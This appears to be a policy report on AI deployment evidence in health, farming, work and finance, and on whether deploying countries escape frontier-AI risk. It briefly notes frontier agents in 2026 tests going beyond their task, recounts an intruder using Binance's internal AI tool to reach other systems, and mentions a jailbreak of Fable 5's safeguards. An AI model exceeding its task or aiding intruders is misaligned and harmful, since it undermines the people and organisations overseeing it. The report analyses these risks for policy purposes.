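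Breast cancer screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, according to *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026). The false-alarm rate was the same in both groups. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI also cut radiologists' screen-reading work by 44% and increased the number of cancers detected by 29%.

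The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next appointment. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial tested whether AI was no more than 20% worse than two radiologists, and the upper limit of 1.18 just meets that standard.

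The trial therefore shows that AI can save radiologists a lot of time without making screening noticeably less safe, but not that it reduces interval cancers or deaths. Some of the extra cancers AI found may have been slow-growing ones that would never have harmed the patient.

The result has a good chance of holding up in wider use, because the researchers tested the system on about 53,000 women in a population screening programme rather than on old images. A country where only one radiologist reads each mammogram would save less time, since much of the saving in Sweden came from dropping the second reader.

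### Clinical advice in Kenya

Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi and neighbouring Kiambu, has tested AI Consult, a tool that checks a clinician's electronic notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general model adapted here to a particular job.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) examined AI Consult in everyday care in a study by Penda and OpenAI, and the first results were encouraging. Over about 40,000 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors (Muriuki, 2025). A clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) about a child whose condition she would have missed without the tool. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

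In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether fewer errors would mean healthier patients. Their randomised trial ran at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025 and enrolled 9,691 patients. They assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the work of doctors, to work with or without the tool. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

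Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. Neither difference was statistically significant. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and only 24 in the control group.

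AI improved the clinicians' paperwork. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to approve the diagnosis, notes and treatment plan when the clinician had used AI. But the trial found no significant difference in the use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure and child malnutrition. A study of the notes alone would have made the tool seem more useful to patients than the trial could show.

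One possible reason is that clinicians often did not act on the advice. Experts rated about 92% of a sample of 1,000 serious warnings as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 20% of them fully and 57% partly, and ignored the rest. The experts thought the clinician's choice was unjustified in 72% of cases. A better model than GPT-4o would not solve this problem unless clinicians trusted it more or had more time to respond.

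The trial's best estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more, so a worthwhile benefit remains possible. The model cost about four cents per patient. If the best estimate is right, Penda would spend about $8 on the model for each failure prevented, not counting software and training. A deployment-first government could reasonably buy such a tool, but it could not yet promise voters that the tool would improve their health.

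### Deterioration alerts in Toronto

CHARTWatch, at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, predicts which patients are likely to get dangerously worse. *From compute to care* describes it as a narrow system that runs on a local hospital server. Every hour, it collects patients' test results, vital signs and personal details, and estimates their risk. It alerts doctors by phone when a patient's risk is high, and emails nurses a summary twice a day.

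Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024) evaluated the system in a non-randomised controlled study. They compared the hospital's general medicine patients before and after the system was introduced, and also followed patients in specialist wards that did not receive the alerts. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* reports that the study covered 13,649 general medicine admissions and 8,470 in the comparison wards. Unexpected deaths in general medicine fell by 26%, according to *Canada’s new AI strategy is ambitious and the hard part starts now*.

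That would be a remarkable effect, but the evidence for it is weaker than a randomised trial's. Specialist wards treat different patients from general medicine, where something else may have changed over the same period. The hospital also introduced a new procedure for high-risk patients along with the software. If the procedure caused most of the effect, a hospital that installed only the software would see a smaller one.

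The Canadian government now wants to repeat this success elsewhere through a C$200 million programme of health projects. The result has not yet been shown to hold at other hospitals. To avoid a failure like that of Epic's sepsis tool, each new hospital would need to check the predictions against its own patients and make sure staff had time to respond.

### Monsoon forecasts in India

A farmer who plants after the first rain can lose the crop if a long dry spell follows. In May and June 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent about 38 million farmers in 13 states text messages predicting when continuous rain would begin in their area. PxD, a partner in the project, reports in *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* that the messages went out two to four weeks in advance.

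*Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which combines two AI weather models, one from Google and one from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, with a statistical model of past rainfall. The statistical model updates its estimate each week that the rains have not arrived. In one region, the historical record gives a 9% chance that they will start in the week after 26 June. If they have not started by 26 June, only later dates remain possible. Those dates account for about 21% of past years, so the chance for the following week rises to about 42% (roughly 9 ÷ 21).

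Farmers can see that it has not rained, so a useful forecast has to do better than this updated estimate. The AI models alone could not do so several weeks ahead, but the combined system could. Its forecasts for the following week scored about 15% better on a standard measure of accuracy, and it kept a smaller advantage up to four weeks ahead. In 2025 it correctly predicted an unusual pause of nearly three weeks in the monsoon's progress.

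The University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change* reports that both AI models are built for weather and can run on a desktop computer. This supports the Indian economists' preference for small, specialised systems, although organisations abroad had to develop them first.

The evidence that the forecasts helped farmers is weaker. The Press Information Bureau reports that 31% to 52% of surveyed farmers changed their land preparation or sowing because of the forecasts. According to IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods*, the figures came from telephone surveys in the states of Madhya Pradesh and Bihar. Without a comparison group, it is hard to know how many would have changed their plans anyway.

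A randomised trial in the state of Odisha compared 57 administrative blocks where farmers received recorded calls and text messages with 61 where they received only text messages. The researchers surveyed 2,058 farmers. The trial can measure the benefit of adding a call, but not the benefit of the forecast, because both groups received the forecast. PxD lists the experiment as completed but gives no results.

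An earlier randomised trial gives better evidence that farmers use this kind of information. J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India* describes a 2022 trial in 250 villages in Telangana that used a different forecast, produced by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Research. Farmers who learned that the rains would come later than they had expected planted 22% less land, and those who learned they would come earlier planted 21% more. Food consumption per person rose by 7%, or a little under a dollar a month. Floods disrupted the harvest, and the estimates of profit were imprecise.

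Aitken and colleagues argue that researchers should judge forecasts by whether farmers change their decisions, rather than by yields or profits in one season. A cautious farmer may buy drought-resistant seed that produces less in a normal year, which lowers his average yield but also his chance of losing everything. This is a good reason not to rely on yields alone. Judging forecasts by farmers' decisions still requires a fair comparison with farmers who did not receive the forecast, and it requires that farmers understood what the probabilities meant.

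The economist Michael Kremer, who helped to lead the project, estimates that such forecasts probably earn farmers more than $100 for every dollar the government spends. That is possible, since text messages are so cheap that even a small benefit would far exceed their cost. But nobody has published a measurement of the benefit from the 2025 messages.

The project reached 9.45 million farmers in a 2024 pilot and 38 million a year later, but it is unknown whether its effects held at the larger scale. The forecasting system is also changing, so evidence about the 2025 forecasts may not apply to their replacements. For 2026, the government planned to combine AI with weather models from Indian institutes, according to Agri Times' *Government pilots AI based local monsoon forecasting to aid Kharif sowing*. India's weather service then launched its own AI monsoon model in May, as Mukherjee (2026)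 reports in *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*.

### Schools and factories

There is little good evidence on how AI affects learning, despite plenty of research. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) describes a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, of which only 52 could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. Pupils can use the same general-purpose chatbot in both ways, so the number with access to one is almost no guide to how much they learn. Good results from one classroom may also disappear in a larger programme if teachers cannot control how pupils use the tool.

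*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that AI reduced American manufacturers' productivity and profits in the short run as firms reorganised production, especially at older companies. Firms that had adopted AI earlier grew faster over time. The study used Census Bureau data from 2017 and 2021 and covered industrial uses of AI, mostly narrow systems that predate ChatGPT.

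Economists call this pattern a J-curve, because productivity dips before it rises. Firms have to buy equipment, clean up their data and retrain staff before they see a return. The later gains may look larger than they are, since firms that failed along the way drop out of the data. Because of the early dip, a government that judged its adoption programme after a year could cancel it even if it would have worked. But ministers could also use the J-curve to excuse a failing programme indefinitely.

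Modern AI may shorten the delay in offices, where workers can start using a chatbot without new machinery. A factory still has to connect the software to its equipment and make sure mistakes do not stop production or injure someone.

### From tasks to a whole economy

A simple formula gives a rough estimate of how much AI could raise a country's productivity:

**productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving**

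The share is weighted by cost, so a task that takes up 5% of an economy's costs counts as 5%. Suppose AI affects 5% of tasks and makes them 15% cheaper. The gain is 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0075, or 0.75%. If it affects 30% of tasks and makes them 30% cheaper, the gain is 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09, or 9%. These are total gains, which over ten years come to less than 0.1% a year in the first case and almost 0.9% a year in the second.

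The second estimate is twelve times the first because it assumes twice the cost saving and six times the share of tasks. The share is also harder to estimate. Researchers can measure savings on a task by having some people do it with AI and others without, but they cannot run an experiment to find out which tasks future models will be able to do, or how many of those tasks firms will find it worthwhile to hand over. Economists who agree on the results of every trial so far can therefore still reach very different estimates of AI's effect on the economy.

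By the same formula, a large effect on one task may barely change a whole organisation. If reading mammograms made up 1% of a hospital's costs, the 44% cut in that work in the Swedish trial would save the hospital only 0.44% of its costs, before it paid for the software.

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by about 0.66% over ten years. He assumed that AI could help with about 20% of tasks, but that firms would find it profitable to use it for only about a quarter of those within the decade, or 4.6% of all tasks. He then multiplied that share by an average cost saving of 14.4%.

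His estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because it drew on studies of much weaker models. AI agents can do work that those models could not, so the share of tasks is probably larger. If firms used AI for all the tasks he thought it could help with, the same cost saving would produce a gain of about 2.9%. But the low estimates could still be right, since firms may be slow to use better models.

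Canada's hoped-for 3% increase in GDP would require AI to affect about 20% of tasks, with an average saving of 15%. That share of tasks is more than four times the one in Acemoglu's estimate, though it is not absurd with today's models.

The formula measures savings on existing work, so it leaves out some important benefits, such as new medicines and products or finding a cancer earlier at the same cost. It also leaves out the cost of adopting AI and any harm the technology does. It is best used to check whether a promised gain is plausible.

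It can also give a rough idea of what a delay would cost. If the gains build up evenly over ten years and a safety rule delays all of them by three months, output would be about 0.02% lower each year in the low estimate and 0.2% lower in the high one, until the economy caught up. The second loss is substantial for a large economy. But neither the Swedish mammography system nor the Indian monsoon forecasts would have had to wait for tests of frontier models.

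### Jobs for young workers

Cheaper work can also mean fewer jobs, and young people may be affected first, because employers can cut costs by hiring fewer beginners without dismissing anyone. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In August, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they did not find widespread job losses.

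The Banque de France reported a similar pattern in *Generative AI* (2026). Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but total employment had not discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Young Canadians were having more trouble finding work even in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that a weaker economy was at least partly responsible.

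None of these comparisons can fully separate AI from other changes since 2022, such as higher interest rates and the end of the hiring boom in technology. The American and French results are still worrying, because a general slowdown alone would not explain why young people did worse in the most exposed occupations. It could if those occupations, which include software development, were also the most sensitive to interest rates.

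A fall in hiring is easy for governments to miss. Redundancy payments and retraining schemes usually help people who have lost a job, but a graduate who never gets a first job may qualify for neither. Employers could also suffer later. A law firm that replaces its trainees with AI saves money now, but in ten years it will have fewer experienced lawyers to check the AI's work.

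## Whether sector deployment keeps a country clear of frontier risk

Some of the best-tested AI tools, such as the Swedish mammography system, are specialised and do not run on frontier models. A government may therefore hope to benefit from sector-specific AI and leave frontier risk to the countries that build frontier models. That hope depends on the separability claim, which is that a country that only builds applications stays clear of frontier risk. India's technology ministry came close to making this claim in September 2026, when ministry sources said India had no reason to pause because it was not at the frontier.

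### The case for separability

The claim is most convincing for a narrow tool, such as a program that takes a photograph of a leaf and returns the name of a crop disease with a probability. Even if stolen, the program could not write code or explain how to grow a virus. Clever wording cannot change this because the program does not accept written requests.

A program that diagnoses crop problems can run on a phone with no internet connection. Offline, it gives hackers no route into other systems, and it keeps working if its supplier closes. When it makes a mistake, a farmer may lose part of a crop, and an agronomist can examine the plants and work out what went wrong. Agricultural officials already know how to judge a diagnosis, whereas researchers have no settled way to measure whether a frontier model might undermine human control.

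A country that deploys thousands of these tools adds practically nothing to the chance of a catastrophe, but it can still face a danger it did nothing to create, just as a country that burns no coal still has hotter summers. Frontier risk can reach it through the sector tools themselves, falling prices, and attacks from abroad.

### General models inside sector tools

Developers often build sector-specific AI tools on general models, because adapting one is cheaper than training a new model and because general models can read untidy written notes. Penda Health's advice tool for clinicians in Nairobi, for example, runs on GPT-4o, which can also write software. The developer's instructions limit the tool to its job, but the model still has its other abilities, and a user who gets round the instructions may be able to use them.

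Whether a sector tool runs on a frontier model matters little if the tool only shows text to a clinician. The most likely harms are bad advice and leaked patient data, and someone who wanted a general model for a dangerous purpose could find one more easily elsewhere. The model matters much more if the tool can act, for example by changing prescriptions or transferring money. An agent can do harm with those permissions, and the test-environment incidents of 2026 showed that frontier agents sometimes go well beyond their task. Officials assessing a sector tool's risk should therefore ask which systems it can access as well as which model it uses.

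Suppliers can also update a model they host, which can change the behaviour of every product built on it the same day. A leaf classifier on a phone avoids this problem because it stays the same until somebody replaces it. India's preference for small models would reduce the problem where developers follow it.

### Falling prices

Frontier abilities get cheaper over time. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $100 today would cost about $7.69 after one year and 59 cents after two.

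According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several performance measures. This complicates the separability claim, because a model's size is not a reliable guide to what it can do. A small model in 2028 may have abilities that worried governments in the frontier models of 2026, so a country that chose small models partly for safety would have to test them again.

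The 59-cent figure is an extrapolation, and the rate of decline varies widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one estimate of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. It also cites a study that found yearly falls of 24.5-fold for one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold for another.

| Yearly fall in cost | Cost of a $100 task after one year | After two years |
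|---|---|---|
| 3.23-fold | $30.96 | $9.59 |
| 10-fold | $10.00 | $1.00 |
| 13-fold | $7.69 | $0.59 |
| 24.5-fold | $4.08 | $0.17 |
| 1,000-fold | $0.10 | $0.0001 |

The extrapolation could also fail because benchmark scores are a poor measure of performance on real tasks. A cyberattack may take hundreds of steps, and a cheap model that matches an older frontier model on short questions may still fail partway through. Shortages of chips or electricity could slow the fall in prices. The AI is also only part of the cost of doing harm. Making a pathogen still requires a laboratory, materials and practical skill, and their cost does not fall 13-fold each year.

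Cheaper models also help defenders. A hospital that cannot afford an AI search for flaws in its software this year may be able to afford one next year. But it has to run the search and then repair the flaws it finds, while an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw.

### Attacks from abroad

An attacker with a frontier model can choose a target in any country. When Anthropic unveiled its Mythos model in April 2026, India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, consulted Indian lenders, government officials and the US Federal Reserve about the risks, according to NDTV's *RBI In Talks With Banks To Assess Risks Posed By Anthropic's Mythos*. Its preliminary view was that Mythos could make it faster to find and exploit software flaws. That would put an Indian bank at risk whether or not it had bought an AI product.

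Biological risk is an even clearer case. An engineered pathogen could infect people in a country that uses no AI at all.

Sector deployment can increase a country's exposure to frontier risk by giving attackers more targets. A recent example is the theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, in October 2026. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes the exchange's account of the theft.

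The attack began in June, when an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a developer tool that hackers had tampered with. Binance detected the infection, replaced his computer and reset his passwords, but by then the hackers had learned who his colleagues were and what they did. In September they posed as a fictitious company and approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews, including a video call with the company's supposed chief executive, they sent him a coding test that contained malware.

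On 20 October the hackers used his computer, together with one of Binance's internal AI tools, to take control of systems belonging to two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises payments from the wallets. Within four minutes they had emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the currency XRP, then moved on to bitcoin and other currencies. By 3 November Binance and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

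Ori Segal, who runs a security company, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new thing about the Binance hack was that the hackers used the exchange's own AI. He thinks none of the other steps needed an AI model. Constantin (2026) reports in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* that other experts believe North Korean hackers do use AI to research and deceive their targets. Both could be right, since hackers may use AI for work they could also do without it.

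The theft is weak evidence about frontier models, because it was far from a catastrophe and the hackers might have reached the two developers by some other route. It is better evidence that an organisation's own AI can help an intruder move from one computer to the next. A hospital that gives an assistant access to its records, pharmacy and appointments gives intruders a similar opportunity, even if the assistant runs on a small local model. Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn the affected engineers' credentials (Cabral, 2026, *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*).

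### What medical-device approval covers

Supporters of separability rely on sectoral regulators to keep deployed AI safe. In medicine they have a good deal to rely on. The details differ between countries, but a diagnostic AI usually goes through these steps:

1. The manufacturer states an intended use, such as flagging suspected lung cancer on chest X-rays of adults.
2. The intended use determines the risk class. Software whose mistakes could delay cancer treatment faces stricter rules than an app that records sleep.
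3. The manufacturer collects evidence that the product is accurate and secure, and that the company can control its quality.
4. For riskier products, somebody else checks the evidence. In the United States this is the Food and Drug Administration. In Britain and the EU it is usually a private body that the authorities have approved for the work.
5. After the product goes on sale, the manufacturer monitors it and reports serious incidents. The regulator can have a dangerous product withdrawn, and a significant change may need fresh approval.

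Reviewing a tool for its intended use works well when the tool is narrow, because nearly everything that could go wrong falls within that use. It works less well when the tool is built on a general model. Reviewers of a medical tool would check how it reads X-rays, but would have no reason to check whether the same model could help someone break into a power station. The company that trained the model may also be outside the regulator's reach, because it sells a general service and not a medical device.

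Step 5 also causes a practical difficulty. A regulator approves the version it has seen, while developers frequently replace their general models. A manufacturer can ask its supplier to keep an old version running, but the supplier may eventually retire it, and the old version may be easier to attack.

### How bank supervisors treat frontier AI

Bank supervisors have broader powers because they supervise the whole institution, not just a product. They license banks, set rules for their systems, inspect them and order them to fix problems. The Reserve Bank of India applied several of these powers to AI in 2026.

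The Reserve Bank of India issued an advisory to commercial banks on 27 April and extended it to other payment companies on 1 June. KPMG's *RBI advisory on AI-ACT&RS* (2026), a summary by a consultancy that sells help with compliance, divides the advice into two parts. To defend against attackers who use AI, banks should plan as if an intruder were already inside their systems, fix flaws in critical systems faster, keep lists of their software components and rehearse AI-assisted attacks. For their own AI, they should keep an inventory of important systems, check outputs, control changes, assess outside suppliers and have a fallback ready.

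The Reserve Bank also wants banks to treat AI agents as privileged users, like system administrators. Each agent should have only the access it needs, ask for approval before certain actions and leave a complete record. These controls would make it harder for hackers to use a bank's internal AI tool the way they used one at Binance.

In June the Reserve Bank gave banks until the end of the month to complete board-approved assessments of their weaknesses and prepare plans with deadlines, according to Outlook Business' *RBI moves to shield banks from emerging AI threats*. The same month it published a draft framework that would require banks to be able to immediately shut down any AI model they run, according to Business Today's *RBI wants banks to have an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). On 3 December it issued guidance on managing model risk, including independent validation of models that banks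 obtain from outside, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems*.

*Regulatory Initiatives in the Financial Sector*, a chapter of the Reserve Bank of India's June 2026 stability report, classifies the risks that frontier models pose to financial institutions as mainly operational. Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed systems, processes or people, or from outside events. Examples include interrupted services, stolen data and lost customer confidence. The Reserve Bank adds that shared vulnerabilities and dependence on a few suppliers could turn this into a risk to the whole financial system.

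The classification lets banks act without first settling whether AI might escape human control, because they already have managers, budgets and reporting procedures for operational risk. However, it covers only harm to finance. The Reserve Bank can order an Indian bank to repair its software, but it cannot order an American developer to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, and a pathogen would do most of its damage outside banks.

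The Reserve Bank of India also wants banks to adopt AI. One of its officials said in a speech that it saw AI "as a capability to be responsibly harnessed and not merely as a risk". Encouraging adoption and limiting risk are usually compatible, but they conflict when a backup system would make a useful product too expensive.

Banks may also struggle to find people who can do the work. Business Standard's *AI risks, Reserve Bank of India nudge spur a cybersecurity talent rush* (2026) reports that closer scrutiny has led financial firms to hire more security chiefs while skilled staff are scarce. A smaller bank that cannot compete for skilled staff will probably buy its security from an outside company, which may also serve many other banks.

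### When everyone depends on one model

A regulator who examines one institution at a time can miss the risk that many will fail together. Suppose a hospital group, a bank and a power company each lose their AI systems on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, all three fail on the same day about once in a million days (0.01³), or once in 2,700 years. If all three use one upstream model, and its failure causes every outage, they fail together on 1% of days, or three or four times a year. Either way, each regulator would see a 1% outage rate in its own records.

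Real systems fall between these extremes, since some faults are local. But an outage is only the most visible kind of shared failure. After a bad update, every bank that uses a model might miss the same type of fraud. An attacker who discovers wording that makes the model ignore its instructions could try it on all the model's customers. The institutions also depend on each other, so a hospital backup plan that assumes a working electricity supply doesn't cover a day when the power company has problems too.

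A Reserve Bank of India survey of 33 banks and 10 large non-bank lenders gives some idea of the financial sector's dependence on outside suppliers. AI-enabled attacks were the respondents' greatest concern for the next year, followed by reliance on outside suppliers. Of the respondents, 93% depended at least partly on outside companies for security work, such as monitoring and responding to incidents. Three-quarters relied at least moderately on outside technology companies for critical applications. Yet 98% rated their own cyber risk as moderate or lower.

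Those answers are consistent, because a bank can manage its own systems well without knowing how many of its competitors use the same supplier. The Reserve Bank warned that a serious incident at one such supplier could spread quickly between institutions. The survey covered technology suppliers of every kind, so it does not show how many Indian banks share an AI model.

Regulators have mostly responded one field at a time. India's securities regulator, for example, set up its own taskforce on AI and cybersecurity in May, according to Business Today's *Here's what DFS Secretary Nagaraju says about banks' preparedness* (2026). A joint cybersecurity strategy for Indian finance would harmonise standards and look at dependencies on other sectors, but it was still a draft in June. Financial regulators would carry it out, so it would not cover hospitals. The August column in Business Standard took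 a wider view, arguing that foreign frontier models become infrastructure once the institutions behind payments, telecoms and health care depend on them.

### Four remedies

Governments have several ways to reduce the danger of shared failure, and none of them is enough alone.

| Remedy | What it helps with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on model suppliers | Unannounced changes, hidden incidents and faults in the model itself | Hard to enforce against a foreign company |
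| Shared testing | Faults that each hospital or bank would miss alone | Everyone inherits any gap in the tests |
| Fallback systems | The harm from any failure, whatever caused it | Expensive to maintain, and staff lose practice |
| Diversity of suppliers | Failure everywhere at once | More suppliers to check, and they may share a model |

Duties on suppliers deal with the problem at its source. Suppliers could be required to warn customers before changing a model, keep the old version available for a fixed period and report incidents to every regulator whose institutions use their models. The EU already has part of this in its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to finance since January 2025 and lets financial supervisors inspect technology suppliers they designate as critical. But those powers exist to protect banks, so a hospital that uses the same supplier benefits only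 incidentally.

Shared testing would spare hospitals and banks from paying separately for the same checks. A Reserve Bank committee has proposed a common "sandbox" in which financial firms could try out AI, along with shared infrastructure and local models, according to Outlook Business' *RBI Panel Proposes 26-Point Framework to Build AI in Financial Sector*. Firms could use the sandbox to find faults early. However, every bank could come to depend on shared infrastructure that nobody can replace, so it would need a backup.

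Fallback systems are the most dependable remedy, because they help with outages, attacks and bad updates, and need no cooperation from the supplier. They are also easy to cut. In the Swedish trial, AI reduced radiologists' screen-reading work by 44%. If a hospital cut its reading staff to match and then lost the AI, the remaining staff would have to do about 79% more reading than usual to keep up (100 ÷ 56). A hospital must either give up some of the savings to keep enough readers, or accept that screening will stop for a while if the AI fails.

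Using different models makes small failures more common and large ones rarer. Suppose each model fails independently on 1% of days. If all the country's banks use one model, they will all be in trouble on 1% of days. If half of them use a second model instead, some banks will be in trouble on about 2% of days, but all of them will be in trouble on only one day in 10,000. This benefit shrinks if the models have learned the same mistakes from similar data, and it disappears if the banks are using two products that run on the same model.

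A government could start by listing the AI models that essential services depend on. The Reserve Bank already expects banks to record their AI systems and what those systems depend on. If hospitals and power companies also had to name their upstream models, one public office could count how many essential services would stop if a particular model failed. Where the count was high, the office could require fallbacks and a second supplier, and it could exempt a clinic with a single small program from the paperwork. It would have to guard the list, which would be just as useful to an attacker.

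Of these four remedies, only duties on suppliers could reduce the danger from a pathogen or from a model that escapes its developer's control. Those duties would have to cover dangerous abilities as well as reliable service.

### The incident data that would settle the question

Public data on AI incidents are too thin to show how often frontier risk reaches countries that only deploy AI. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026), is typical. It is a short AI-generated summary of a news article, according to which hackers stole more than $600 million with the help of deepfakes, social engineering and automated searches for flaws. To test the separability claim, a researcher would need to know much more about each incident:

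- the model and version involved, and whether it was a frontier model, an older open-weight model or a narrow tool
- whether the attacker used AI, the victim's AI gave the attacker a way in, or both
- whether the attack would have worked without AI or with a cheaper model
- which other organisations used the same upstream model, and whether they had trouble at the same time
- near misses, and the number of similar systems that ran without an incident.

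The last item matters because a count of incidents means little unless we know how many systems could have had an incident. A country with more AI will have more incidents even if each system is very safe.

With such records, researchers could compare organisations that use only narrow local tools with similar ones that use general models or no AI. If frontier-assisted attacks harmed all of them at about the same rate, avoiding frontier models would offer no protection. If users of narrow tools suffered much less, and being smaller or less digital did not fully explain the difference, the separability claim would have real support, at least for cyberattacks. Researchers could also use the records to measure how long an ability takes to pass from frontier models to the cheap ones that criminals use, which would be a better guide than benchmark prices.

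Such a comparison could not settle the question for the worst risks. Ten years without an engineered pandemic could happen whether the yearly risk was very low or several per cent. At 5% a year, a country would have about a 60% chance of avoiding one for a decade (0.95¹⁰).

The records would also be only as good as the reports they are based on. The Reserve Bank's survey found that Indian financial firms need to get better at preserving digital evidence after an attack. According to Segal, an engineer who catches malware from a fake job interview also has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting that he was looking for another job. Segal proposes that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports such a mistake, and says almost none have done so.

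## What a country without frontier developers can do about catastrophic risk

A disaster caused by frontier AI could harm a country that only deploys AI, but that country may have little reason to spend money on preventing one. If one government pays to make frontier models safer, every other country benefits whether or not it contributed, so each can hope that someone else will pay. This free-rider problem can lead a government to neglect a danger that its ministers believe is real.

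### The free-rider problem in numbers

Suppose, using invented figures, that spending $1 billion on safeguards would cut the chance of a $50 trillion global loss by 0.01 percentage points. The expected benefit to the world is 0.0001 × $50 trillion, or $5 billion, five times the cost. A country that would bear 4% of the loss gets only 4% of that benefit, or $0.2 billion. Whoever pays breaks even only if they would bear at least 20% of the loss ($1 billion ÷ $5 billion).

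| Who pays the $1 billion | Share of the global loss | Their expected benefit | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One country | 4% | $0.2 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| Five such countries | 20% | $1 billion | 0 |
| Ten such countries | 40% | $2 billion | +$1 billion |
| The whole world | 100% | $5 billion | +$4 billion |

Countries that form a group can still be tempted to free-ride. If ten countries split the cost equally, each pays $0.1 billion for a benefit of $0.2 billion. But a country that stays out while the other nine pay gets the same benefit without paying. A treaty that takes effect only if all ten join would help, because a country that refused would then lose the benefit too.

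The calculation treats every country's share of the loss as known, but exposure could be very unequal. A pandemic might kill a larger share of people in a country with few hospitals, yet measuring the loss in dollars would give that country little weight because its people are poor. The calculation also assumes that the spending works. If it had only an even chance of working, the expected benefit would halve and the break-even share would rise to 40%. The calculation also leaves out other benefits of the spending, such as skilled testers who can check the government's own software.

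By the same arithmetic, a country that would bear a quarter of the loss should pay for the safeguards by itself, since it would get $1.25 billion back. The United States and China are the most likely to be in this position, but they also have the most to lose if safety work slows their own developers. Other governments may be willing to pay but have no way to affect what American and Chinese developers do.

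### The American restrictions of June 2026

In June 2026, foreign governments learned how little control they had. Anthropic had first offered its Mythos model in April to a small group of companies and agencies, which used it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. It then extended access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study. The EU received an offer in early June after weeks of negotiation.

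On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and from Fable 5, the public version with stronger safeguards. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, as well as Anthropic's foreign staff. The company could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Officials appeared worried about a "jailbreak", a way round Fable's safeguards that would let users exploit its hacking abilities. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had uncovered only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but wanted this done through a transparent process set out in law.

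The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that, before this order, the Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The department had also advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada went to court to overturn the order. If the department's new reading of its powers survives, it could cut off foreign users of other cloud-based AI services in the same way.

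On 26 June the department exempted some "trusted partners" from the ban on Mythos 5. All of them were American, according to *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) by Chatham House, the British foreign-affairs institute. OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request. The department lifted its restrictions on Anthropic on 30 June, after 18 days. Newsday reported that Fable 5 returned to the public the next day, while Mythos 5 went back at first only to American organisations the government had approved.

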